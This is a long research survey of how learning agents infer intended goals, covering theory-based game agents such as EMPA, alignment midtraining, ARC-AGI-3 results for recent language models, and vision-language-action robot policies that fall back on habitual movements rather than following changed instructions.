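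Agents trained on rewards alone tended to follow colour. Other agents also learned to predict short explanations that mentioned only one feature, such as shape. When tested, these agents chose by the explained feature more than 85% of the time, although the explanations did not change the rewards. The result comes from three training runs per condition, but the effect is large.

In that experiment, the explanations resolved an ambiguity between goals that the reward had left open. But explanations about texture worked as well as explanations about shape, so the agents followed whichever feature the designer had named, human-like or not. The agents had no prior knowledge of language and learned what the words referred to during training. In Bayesian terms, the explanations were extra evidence about the goal, serving the same purpose as examples that distinguish one possible goal from another.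 The people who described Kumar and colleagues' boards supplied no such evidence, because they were only describing a pattern.

In a more recent parallel from language models, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught models about the values they were meant to have. Their method, described in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trains a model on extra documents after its general training and before its final tuning. In a toy example from a post about this work, two models received identical tuning on conversations that expressed preferences among cheeses. One had first trained on documents that explained those preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by pro-American values. Each model then generalized according to the explanation in its documents.

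Other results suggest this method has limited reach. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested midtraining on documents about a charter that models were supposed to follow, many of which included demonstrations of models doing so. When an equal amount of general description replaced the demonstrations for two clauses, midtraining helped less with those clauses. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, effects that appeared in situations similar to those in the documents tended to disappear after the model's later reasoning training, and they did not carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

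## Agents working out the goal of an unfamiliar game

Kumar and colleagues' grid agents had learned in training that red tiles earned points. In an unfamiliar game, a player often also has to work out what counts as winning. One way to prepare a machine for this is to build human expectations into a language for describing games and have the machine find the description that fits.

Researchers call this theory-based reinforcement learning. Tsividis and colleagues built one such agent, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent), for *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*.

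### Writing down the rules of a game

EMPA receives a list of objects and their locations, along with a record of which ones interacted, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize them visually. From this it tries to reconstruct the game's rules in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). A VGDL description specifies how each class of object behaves, for instance whether it stays still, flies in a straight line or chases something. It also specifies what happens when objects of two classes touch. One may push, destroy or pick up the other, and the effect can depend on what the player is carrying. Finally, the description gives the conditions for winning and losing. EMPA considers only conditions that are met when the number of objects in some class falls to zero. For example, a player might win when no flags are left and lose when no avatars are left.

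Even with ten classes of object, this allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. EMPA scores each description θ by Bayes' rule, using the situations *s* it has observed and the actions *a* it has taken:

$$p(\theta\mid s,a)\propto p(s\mid\theta,a)\,p(\theta)$$

It gives every description the same prior probability, *p*(θ). The human-like bias is therefore in the language of the descriptions, which divides the world into lasting objects that affect one another only by contact, as core knowledge does.

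The language also determines how EMPA explores. Given these rules, the most informative event is always a contact between two classes that have not yet touched, so EMPA plans ways to cause such contacts, sometimes by a long route. To choose its moves, it uses the most probable description to simulate what would happen next. It scores simulated situations higher for reaching a goal, completing a subgoal such as fetching a key, or getting closer to either. It discards those that contain too little that is new, which keeps the search manageable.

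### How EMPA compares with people

Tsividis and colleagues tested EMPA on 90 games, made by varying the objects, rules or winning conditions of 27 originals. Three hundred people played six games each, with every object shown as a plain coloured block. The researchers told them which keys to use and asked them to figure out the rest. To compare players, they calculated learning efficiency:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}}\times\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{actions used}}$$

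A player who wins all five levels of a game in 500 actions scores 0.01, which is 12.5 times as much as the 0.0008 for a player who wins two of the five in 1,000 actions.

EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 of the 90 games. That is a wide range, but EMPA was more efficient than people on about two thirds of the games. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm that starts with no knowledge of games, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 actions, about as fast as the median person. DDQN needed 250,000 actions to win two levels and never won the other three.

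The gap with DDQN is weaker evidence about human-like biases than its size suggests, because deep reinforcement learning algorithms still act at random during their first thousand actions, as Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge. Most people have finished by then.

Removing parts of EMPA is more informative. When the researchers replaced planned exploration with occasional random moves, the agent failed badly at games in which a player must fetch a key or cross a busy road before finding out how to win. When they removed subgoals, credit for getting closer, or the filter on imagined situations, it could not win any level of some games. Removing several planning aids at once made it fail more often. These results show that a good description of a game is of limited use to an agent that can't search for evidence or plan with what it has found. But the researchers never removed objects or contact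 rules from the language, so the experiment doesn't show how much the object and physics priors contributed alone.

### Expectations about what games are for

EMPA doesn't assume that a game has only one way to win, so after a victory it may look for others, whereas people tend to repeat what worked. People are reasonably guessing that the designer intended only one way to win, but the same habit led thirty people to go straight to the princess and miss the hidden rewards. Looking for other ways to win slows EMPA down in ordinary games, but it would have been an advantage in that one.

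Other researchers have tried to supply what EMPA lacks. Pouncy (2022), in *Theory-based reinforcement learning*, points out that any language rich enough to describe the environments people can learn will probably contain many theories that fit the same observations, so a learner needs further biases to choose among them. Pouncy separates syntactic biases, which concern a theory's structure, from semantic biases, which concern its content. An assumption that every effect needs a contact would be a syntactic bias, and an assumption that things which chase you are harmful would be a semantic one. Semantic biases include more than the semantic prior, which comes from an object's looks or name. Pouncy and Gershman (2022), in *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning*, found that people use both kinds of bias, and that an agent with both learns in a more human-like way. This is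 evidence about how people learn, and an agent that closely resembles a person can still make the mistakes a person would make.

Nobody seems to have tried EMPA on CoinRun, but EMPA's design suggests that it would learn to head for the coin wherever it was placed. EMPA can only represent winning conditions that involve the number of objects in a class, such as "no coins left", so "go right" has a prior probability of zero. After a single ordinary level, EMPA could conclude that collecting the coin wins.

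EMPA's built-in priors work well on these games, but they limit which goals it can learn. If a designer wanted the character to reach the end of the level, EMPA could never learn that goal, however many examples it saw, unless some object disappeared when the character got there. The priors work because the people who wrote the agent's language also knew what kind of goal the games would have. All 90 games fit VGDL, and Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would do as well in environments further from the agent's set of hypotheses.

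In the maze with a red line and a yellow gem, EMPA would face two classes of object it had never touched. It would presumably touch both to find out what they do, so it would not have to generalize by shape or colour. That is a sensible way to resolve an ambiguous goal as long as the agent still receives a reward signal and touching the wrong object does no lasting harm.

### Learning the rules from somebody else

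People often learn what a game is about by being told. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built an agent that combines advice with its own play. For a theory *T* of the game, experience *E* and a message *L* from an earlier player, it calculates

$$P(T\mid E,L)\propto P(E\mid T)\,P(L\mid T)\,P(T)$$

The theories are again VGDL descriptions, but the prior favours simple ones. Each pair of objects has a 25% chance of interacting, and the disappearance of each object has a 10% chance of counting towards winning or losing. A theory in which one more object's disappearance counts therefore has about one-ninth the prior probability of an otherwise identical theory. This brings the agent closer to the human expectation that EMPA lacked.

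The agent estimates *P*(*E* | *T*) by replaying its own actions 20 times under each theory and counting how often the simulation produces what actually happened. It estimates *P*(*L* | *T*) by giving a language model the theory and measuring how likely the model is to write exactly the message the agent received. In an invented example, the odds that yellow blocks are deadly start at 1 to 3, and advice to avoid yellow is 12 times as probable from someone who thinks yellow is deadly as from someone who doesn't. The advice raises the odds to 4 to 1 before the agent has touched anything yellow.

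The researchers tested this on ten games with 120 people, who had a limited number of lives per game (the paper gives both 10 and 15). Messages from earlier human players cut the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25, and the agent's from 2.5 to 1.25. About 64% of the messages explained something about how to win, and those that described the winning conditions in detail particularly helped both people and agents.

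However, 11% of the messages contained mistakes. In one game, a message warned against green blocks, which were harmless. The person and the agent who read it avoided green blocks completely for their first three attempts, while other players touched them five times on average. The agent had no way to judge whether its adviser was reliable.

Correct advice could also narrow what agents explored. Colas and colleagues ran chains of ten agents, each with two lives and a message from the previous agent. Agents could survive one game either by eliminating attackers or by recapturing damaged bases, and a message could describe only one of these. Later agents sometimes did worse than earlier ones because the message steered them away from the alternative, much as preschoolers neglected a toy's other functions after an adult demonstrated one.

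Advice about how to win is evidence about the goal, like the explanations that Lampinen and colleagues gave their agents. Unlike a prior, it comes from somebody who has played this particular game, so it can be right even if the game's designer ignored every convention.

Colas and colleagues also tested a language model, LLaMA-3.1-70B, with no built-in theory of games. It never won more than one level of any game, and in seven of the ten games it often won none. Newer language models do considerably better.

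### Games that rely only on core knowledge

Liu and colleagues used ARC-AGI-3 for their think-aloud study. It is a benchmark of 135 games without instructions or stated goals, built by the ARC Prize Foundation. As the foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help.

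The designers built the games using only core knowledge, by which they mean lasting objects, simple geometry, basic physics such as gravity and bouncing, and things that act with intent. They banned letters and numbers, pictures of familiar things such as keys and flowers, and conventions such as green meaning "go". They kept their working titles for the games private and published four-character codes instead, since a title might give away the goal. In effect, they applied the "meaning masked" treatment from the key-and-door game to a whole benchmark, while leaving objects and physics intact.

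Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy tutorial that random play sometimes wins. Later levels had to remain unbeaten after a million random actions. People can solve every game. Scores depend on how many actions an agent needs compared with people, so an agent that finds a solution by chance after a long search gets little credit.

When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to Buntz (2026) in *Research & Development World*.

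### Mistaking a new game for an old one

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) then examined 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. AI coding tools compared each model's written reasoning with a correct strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning is normally hidden, so its explanations came from a separate test mode in which the model was asked for them.

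Most often, the models identified what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player turns a bucket and dips it in paint to reproduce a target pattern. Opus 4.7 observed both the turning and the dipping within six moves, but never worked out that it could combine them to reproduce the pattern.

The models also repeatedly mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Breakout, Pong and CoinRun. In ls20, where the player has to find the right combination of keys, GPT-5.5 treated the game as similar to Breakout and used its moves on actions that would have made sense in Breakout.

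Opus 4.7 won the first level of a game called ka59 with a wrong theory of how the game worked. The game has two target outlines and two characters that the player can switch between. Opus concluded that clicking teleported the character it was controlling, and the level was easy enough that it still finished in 37 actions. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things into place, but Opus had settled on the rule "click each target to fill it" and kept clicking. It scored 2.04% on the game.

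The first level of ka59 resembled an ordinary CoinRun level, because winning it was consistent with both the true theory of the game and a false one. The second level provided evidence to distinguish the two theories, but Opus failed to learn from it. This is still a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization, because Opus did not competently pursue any goal on the second level.

GPT-5.5 failed differently on the same game. It correctly identified the two outlines and the second character but never settled on that interpretation. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect but then moved on to interpretations based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. According to ARC Prize, Opus compressed its observations into the wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 failed to compress them at all.

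People also tend to compare an unfamiliar game to ones they know. Liu and colleagues' human players did this, but they usually dropped an analogy that didn't work, and they did so more readily than the models, which gave them an advantage. The models had absorbed the same cultural knowledge from human writing, and it led them to look for the wrong things in games designed to make that knowledge useless.

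### The reversal in September 2026

Four months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard test setup and 99.9% on an adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Under the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that Astra can keep using them.

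Readers may suspect that an adapted setup has the answers built into it. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet addressed this concern when OpenAI reported results for an earlier model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet ruled out setups that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general-purpose settings available to every customer. Preserving a model's own reasoning is one of these general-purpose settings.

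Astra's weights were the same in both setups, so its learned priors about objects, physics and games were also the same. Yet at maximum reasoning effort, its score rose from 62.7% on the standard setup to 98.6% on the other. Many of its failures on the standard setup must therefore have come from losing track of what it had already worked out. Earlier models may have failed partly for the same reason, which is a reason not to treat their scores of under 1% as a measure of how human-like their biases were.

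Astra also needed less experience than people. At maximum effort on the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The human figures come from roughly 500 members of the public, and the median for each level covers only those who completed it, so people who gave up don't make the comparison easier for Astra. The foundation found that once a model has grasped how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they eventually succeeded.

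These results show that a machine can find the goal of an unfamiliar game without being told. But the conditions were easier than CoinRun's in one respect. A level of ARC-AGI-3 ends only when the player meets the real winning condition, so a model that pursues a proxy finds out when the level doesn't end. The player is also still learning when it tries its theory again on the next level. The CoinRun agent had already finished learning when it reached levels where pursuing its proxy no longer achieved the intended goal.

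### What Astra's notes reveal

Astra's notes on the standard setup closely resemble the descriptions EMPA was built to write. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position and direction and that it is carrying nothing. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms that Astra identified by colour. A third lists the coordinates of the controls for each part. When the foundation let it write and run code, Astra built separate programs for a maze game's walls, combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened.

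Nobody gave Astra this format, so one could take the notes as evidence that it had acquired something like human object and physics priors from its training. *From Interaction to Abstraction* (2026) offers some independent support for human-like learning in such models. It compared a reasoning model, conventional reinforcement learning agents and Bayesian agents with recordings of people's play and brain activity and, according to its title, found evidence that reasoning models learn games like humans.

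But the games could explain the notes. The designers built every level out of distinct objects that move, collide and block one another. Any system that plans successfully has to keep track of those objects, and one that clicks on cells has to record their coordinates. So a learner with no initial preference for objects might end up with the same notes. The notes also come from the setup in which Astra scored lower. In the adapted setup, much of its reasoning is hidden even from the foundation.

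Another possibility is that Astra had practised on many similar puzzles. The foundation believes models did this for its two earlier benchmarks. In one test, Gemini 3 correctly used those benchmarks' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. The foundation tried to prevent a repeat by making the games new and unlike one another. If Astra succeeded through practice, its expectations would be adapted to games like these and might not resemble a person's elsewhere.

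A better test would include games that people find unnatural, such as one whose winning condition depends on scattered cells that form no visible object. A player with a strong object prior should find such a game much harder than an ordinary one, as people did with Kumar and colleagues' machine-made boards. If Astra slowed down as much as people do, that would suggest it shares their prior. If it solved both kinds of game equally fast, it would have worked out the same goals as people in a less human way. ARC-AGI-3 can't separate these explanations, because its designers kept only games that people could solve.

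### Changing the names

ARC-AGI-3 uses no words. In text games, researchers can instead keep the rules and change the names, which for language models is the closest equivalent to changing the graphics of a platform game.

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested four language models on 35 games, including chess, checkers and a version of Pac-Man, all written as formal logical rules. They gave the models a game's complete rules and a sequence of five moves and asked for the resulting state. The table shows how often a model got every detail right.

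| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Unrelated dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro but hardly for GPT-OSS 120B. On this measure, ordinary words such as "chair" and "forest" were the worst replacement for every model, worse than strings of random characters. The researchers suggest that the models got confused because the words carried meanings that conflicted with the rules. The ordering resembles the one for human players, who were slower with misleading pictures than with plain blocks. (On a more lenient score that gives credit for partly correct answers, numbered placeholders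 were slightly worse than dictionary words for Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

In another test, it hardly mattered whether names were meaningful. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built a set of text adventures called Hero's Journey, in which a model reads accounts of earlier quests, infers a hidden rule and then acts on it. For example, the class of a castle's guardian might determine the size of the weapon that defeats it, and the guardian's role might determine the weapon's colour. The entities had either meaningful names, such as "dragon-blooded", or invented ones, such as "krev_A". GPT-5.4-mini did equally well with both, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with the invented names on some tasks.

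The two results need not conflict. In chess or Pac-Man, the original names remind a model of rules it already knows, and those rules are mostly correct. In Hero's Journey, knowing what a ranger is doesn't help a model work out whether it needs a large or small weapon to defeat one. Familiar names there are about as useful as recognizable birds were to people playing Frostbite. The two results also came from different models, which may explain part of the contrast.

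Zheng and colleagues also found a shortcut that didn't depend on names. On some tasks, a model could do fairly well by copying a weapon from one of the accounts it had read, and several models succeeded fairly often while almost completely unable to state the rule. Of the seven people who tried the tasks, those who missed the rule generally couldn't finish efficiently.

Neither experiment required a model to discover a goal, because Świechowski and colleagues supplied all the rules and Zheng and colleagues told the models what they had to accomplish. An experiment could test whether names influence a model's choice of goal by leaving the winning condition unstated and giving an attractive name, such as "treasure", to something irrelevant to winning.

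One game in the first experiment, Farmers, does bear on what a designer wanted. Players grow and trade goods, but whoever wrote the formal rules left two of them out. Read literally, the remaining rules make a player who buys one kind of good lose any other kinds they hold. The Gemini models played as if the missing rules were there and let the player keep everything. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the omission. The researchers counted the models' answers as errors because the task was to apply the rules as written, though the person who wrote the game would probably have preferred those answers.

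## Robot policies that take instructions in language

A robot that takes instructions doesn't have to infer its goal from rewards, because a person states it. Many such robots now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Its largest part is a vision-language model that has already learned from pictures and text what words such as "bowl" mean. A VLA therefore starts with something close to a person's semantic prior and is also told the goal, so it ought to have a good chance of generalizing the way people intended.

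*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence builds a robot policy that takes instructions in language. The model starts from Gemma 3, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, and adds a network of 860 million parameters called the action expert. The core training data are demonstrations in which a person operates a robot, each labelled with an instruction. Training raises the probability of the demonstrated movements given the images, the positions of the robot's joints and the instruction. To produce a movement, the action expert turns random numbers into 50 motor commands over five small steps, a method known as flow matching. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then computes a new batch.

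This training scores how closely the policy reproduces the demonstrator's movements. It doesn't separately check whether the policy used the instruction to choose them.

### When the scene gives the task away

Robot demonstrations often repeat one task many times in one scene. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use Bayes' rule to show why the instruction can then become redundant. With *a* for the action, *v* for the image and *l* for the instruction,

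$$p(a\mid v,l)=p(a\mid v)\times\frac{p(l\mid a,v)}{p(l\mid v)}$$

The first factor is the probability of the action given the scene alone. The fraction measures how much better one could guess the instruction after also seeing the action. If each scene comes with only one instruction, the image is enough to identify the instruction, so the top and bottom of the fraction both equal 1 and *p*(*a* | *v*, *l*) = *p*(*a* | *v*).

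Suppose a table has a bowl on the left and a plate on the right. In all 100 demonstrations of this scene, the instruction is "pick up the bowl" and the arm reaches left. A policy can reproduce all of them without using the instruction. Now suppose that 50 of the demonstrations say "plate" instead, and the arm reaches right. Given only the scene, each movement now has a probability of 0.5. The word "bowl" multiplies the probability of a left reach by 1/0.5 = 2, raising it to 1. A policy that ignores the words is wrong half the time, so training pushes it to use them.

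The equation doesn't determine what the first policy should do when somebody asks for the plate, because that instruction never occurred in this scene and the fraction is 0/0. "Reach for the named object" and "reach left" fit all 100 demonstrations equally well, so the policy's inductive biases determine which rule it learns. Researchers hope that pretraining VLAs on language favours "reach for the named object".

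### Tests with missing or changed instructions

Lian and colleagues trained a VLA without showing it the instructions. It succeeded 44.6% of the time on 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, compared with 47.8% for a VLA that received the instructions. They repeated the test on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks divided into four suites. Each scene has one task in three of the suites, while ten tasks share a scene in the fourth, Goal.

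| LIBERO suite | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The 9.8% is about what a policy would score by picking one of the ten Goal tasks at random.

In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy that doesn't need instructions still follows them when it has them. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks that keep LIBERO's scene layouts but ask for a different task from the one the policy practised there. Each is a separating example for the rules "follow the instruction" and "do what one usually does in this scene".

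Physical Intelligence's earlier model π0.5 touched the object named in the instruction in 30.8% of trials. It completed the requested task in 13.2% and the old task in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, completed the requested task in 0.4% of trials and the old one in 78.6%. When the researchers removed the old task's object from the scenes of one suite and kept the same instructions, average success across three models rose from 20% to 40%. The policies could evidently do some of the requested tasks but had gone to the familiar object instead.

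Real robots behave similarly. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked robots in six real scenes for a different object that was visible and within reach. π0.5 completed the task with the requested object in 5.8% of trials and with the original one in 74.2%. For NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, the figures were 3.3% and 90.8%. In simulation, the researchers also tested two policies that learn to predict upcoming video, which should give them a better understanding of physics. These policies still went for the original object in over 96% of trials, so learning to predict video didn't make them follow the new request.

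### Words that set off familiar movements

In the worked example, adding 50 demonstrations with the plate made the instruction necessary. But the bowl was always on the left, so the policy could still learn that "bowl" means "reach left" without learning to recognize a bowl.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested three VLAs on new pairings of layouts and instructions in a simulated coffee-making task. Every object and position had appeared in training, so the tests required no new movements. The robot chose between two objects, so guessing would be right half the time. GR00T-N1.6 picked the correct object in 100% of trials when the instruction said "top" or "bottom", but in only 5% when it said "red" or "blue". In training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement, and the policy still moved down when the red object was at the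 top. A score so far below chance shows that the color words strongly affected the robot's behavior, but in the wrong way.

The other two models failed differently. Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object regardless of the instruction. π0.5 scored between 35% and 70% and often stopped early, perhaps because the word and the image prompted opposite movements that cancelled out.

In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) labelled π0.5's behaviour in 381 trials with altered scenes or instructions. It carried out a familiar behaviour in 69% of trials, usually the scene's original task but sometimes another task from training. It followed the changed requirement, or nearly did, in 27%, and moved without any coherent pattern in 4%.

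Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the two habits most clearly in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They kept a LIBERO scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it, one that had been somewhere else in the demonstrations that named it. They then recorded whether the policy first closed the gripper where the scene's usual task happens, where the named object used to be, or at the named object itself.

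| Model | Place of the scene's usual task | Named object's old place | Named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

The first three models mostly followed a scene shortcut, and the three π models mostly followed an instruction shortcut. This is unusually clear support for the rival claim about human-like priors, at least in these scenes. The π models responded far more to language, which changed the mistake they made, but they almost never reached the requested object.

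### Amplifying the instruction

Counterfactual action guidance, the remedy that Fang and colleagues propose, changes a policy's output while it runs. It first computes the movement the policy would make with the instruction, *a*₁, and then the movement it would make from the image alone, *a*₀. The difference is the instruction's effect, and the method multiplies it by a number ω:

$$a=a_0+\omega(a_1-a_0)$$

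As an invented example, suppose the familiar object is on the left and the requested one is on the right. The arm would move 6 cm left without the instruction and 2 cm left with it, so the instruction shifts the movement 4 cm to the right. ω multiplies that shift. At 1.5 the arm doesn't move (−6 + 1.5 × 4 = 0), and at 3 it moves 6 cm to the right. The researchers used 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depended more on the scene. Larger values also made the movements less accurate.

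The image-only movement can come from the same policy with its instruction removed or from a second policy trained without language. On LIBERO-CF, the first version raised π0.5's success from 13.2% to 16.8%, and the second raised it to 21.7%. Even then, π0.5 completed the old task in 36.2% of trials, more often than the requested one. On a real robot, the second version raised average success by 17.2 percentage points.

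The method assumes that the instruction changes the arm's movement in the right direction, but too weakly. If a policy relies on an instruction shortcut, that direction can be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the positions of objects in LIBERO scenes, π0.5 reached the alphabet soup in 21 of 50 trials without guidance and in 5 with it. Most of the time the gripper closed on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been. Guidance also lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%.

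### Separating two effects of the same words

Zhang and colleagues traced two routes by which an instruction affects π0.5's movements. Both use attention, a mechanism through which parts of the network take in information from other parts. In the first, the grounding route, the parts that process the image take in the object's name, and the action expert then draws on those parts. This route can connect a word to the object's current location. In the second, the action expert takes in the instruction directly.

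The researchers blocked each route in 200 trials with moved objects. With neither route blocked, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 trials. Blocking the grounding route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. These counts exclude cases where an object had moved to another object's old place, since the robot could have reached it by habit. In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. The demonstrations had never required it to choose between looking for the object and remembering its usual place, because both led to the same spot.

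Pathway-separated guidance turns these two tests into a correction. At each small step of flow matching, the method computes the policy's predicted change to the movement, *v*, three times: once normally, once with image processing cut off from the object names, and once with the action expert cut off from the instruction. Subtracting the second prediction from the first gives the grounding effect, *v*_g, and subtracting the third gives the direct effect, *v*_d. The method then uses

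$$\tilde v=v+5v_g-v_d$$

which strengthens the first effect and removes the second.

In an invented example, positive numbers stand for actions toward the soup's new place and negative numbers for actions toward its old one. The policy predicts −2, the grounding effect is +1 and the direct effect is −4. The corrected prediction is −2 + 5 + 4 = 7, toward the soup. If the two effects add up, the whole instruction contributes −3, and the prediction without it would be +1. Counterfactual action guidance with ω at 1.5 would then give 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, which is worse than the unguided −2.

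With the method, π0.5 reached 52.6% of moved objects in the LIBERO Object suite, up from 22.0%, and its success rate with them rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose the multiplier of 5 on some of the starting positions they later used for evaluation, so these results may be slightly too high. On LIBERO-CF, where the instruction changes but the scene doesn't, the advantage over the simpler method nearly disappears, with 18.2% success against 17.9%.

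### Demonstrations that require both words and vision

Guidance tries to recover a distinction that the training data left out. Collecting separating examples puts it in. Fang and colleagues compared the two on a real robot that had 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and zero, one or two of each alternative. Adding up their results for four alternative tasks, with ten trials each, gives these totals:

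| Demonstrations of each alternative task | Successes without guidance | Successes with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations helped much more than guidance alone, and using both worked best. Two is far fewer than the 2,000 levels with moved coins that researchers added to CoinRun's training, but the robot policy had first learned from a very large and varied collection of demonstrations.

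*RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) takes the same idea much further by pairing each layout with 4 to 16 tasks. The paper measures ambiguity as the average number of bits needed to identify the task once the scene is known, so a scene with one task has 0 bits and a scene with two equally common tasks has 1. Its training set has 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 for LIBERO.

The policies learned to depend on language. In scenes with instructions about spatial relations, π0.5 selected the right target 99.1% of the time with an instruction and 16.0% without. But when objects swapped places, its score fell to 45.5%, and its predecessor π0's score fell from 98.2% to 0%. In other scenes, which combined properties such as colour, size and shape, recombining familiar words lowered π0.5's score from 100% to 32.4%. Doubling the number of demonstrations barely changed the gap.

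Here, a standard guidance method with essentially the same formula as counterfactual action guidance lowered π0.5's score on familiar tasks from 93.6% to 55.9%, even at a mild setting. Guo and colleagues explain that without an instruction, a policy trained on such ambiguous scenes can only guess among many tasks, so the difference between its predictions with and without the instruction is mostly noise. In the scenes that Fang and colleagues used, one task still dominated, so the policy had a clear habit that guidance could subtract.

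A robot trained on several instructions in one layout can't choose its movements from the scene alone, but it can still learn the rule "bowl means left." To prevent that, the same instruction has to appear in layouts that require different movements. Chen and colleagues did this on a real robot with 400 demonstrations. When all 400 used one layout, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. When the 400 were spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30. Including matching demonstrations from different layouts in the same training update raised this to 35.

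The added demonstrations helped only with what they varied. In one set of simulated scenes, they varied the destinations, but every instruction still mentioned a bowl. The policy learned to go to new destinations but still picked up the bowl when asked for something else. In the worked example, a designer would need layouts that put each object in each position, and demonstrations of both instructions in every layout.

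### Wrong goal or failed grounding

A robot that skilfully puts away the bowl when asked for the plate looks like a case of goal misgeneralization, with "do this scene's usual task" as the proxy goal. The demonstrations were correct, and the robot was capable of the requested behaviour, since two more demonstrations per task were often enough to bring it out. This makes it a stronger case of goal misgeneralization than the Pong agent that tracked its opponent's paddle.

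The instruction shortcut is harder to classify. A robot that grabs the butter because the soup used to be there might be pursuing the goal "go to the soup's old place", or it might be trying to reach the soup using an unreliable cue to its location. Chen and colleagues ran nine trials in which they swapped two objects and then shifted them by a further 10 cm. Each time, the arm adjusted to the shift but followed the wrong object. It used vision to guide its movement but not to choose the target. "Shortcut" is again the safer label, and the underlying fault is in grounding, the connection between a word and the thing in view. π0.5's early stops in the coffee-making task were capability failures.

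### Whether robot training erases word meanings

Jiang and colleagues could identify the requested object from π0.5's internal features almost perfectly, both before and after fine-tuning on the test environment. But they used the features belonging to the instruction, which already contained the object's name, so the result doesn't show that the network connects a word like "soup" to a can on the table. They also found that fine-tuning made these features vary more with the scene and less with the requested object.

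Zhang and colleagues tested the connection to the image more directly. The three π models all descend from PaliGemma, a vision-language model in which an object's name directs attention to that object in the picture. In π0 and π0-FAST, this pattern disappeared after general robot training, before any fine-tuning on LIBERO. π0.5 kept the pattern, and when the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of the name's attention on the bottle's new location rose from 0% to 30%.

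So two models largely lost the instruction's meaning. The third kept the meaning, which influenced how the robot moved, but the robot usually still made its habitual movement. Results also varied by object. For barbecue sauce, π0.5's attention showed little preference for the right bottle, and pathway-separated guidance didn't help.

Across three LIBERO suites with moved objects, π0.5 reached the target in 62.6% of trials, compared with 46.2% for π0-FAST and 37.6% for π0. These results fit the weaker claim that shared meanings make intended behaviour more likely, although the models' robot training also differed in other ways.

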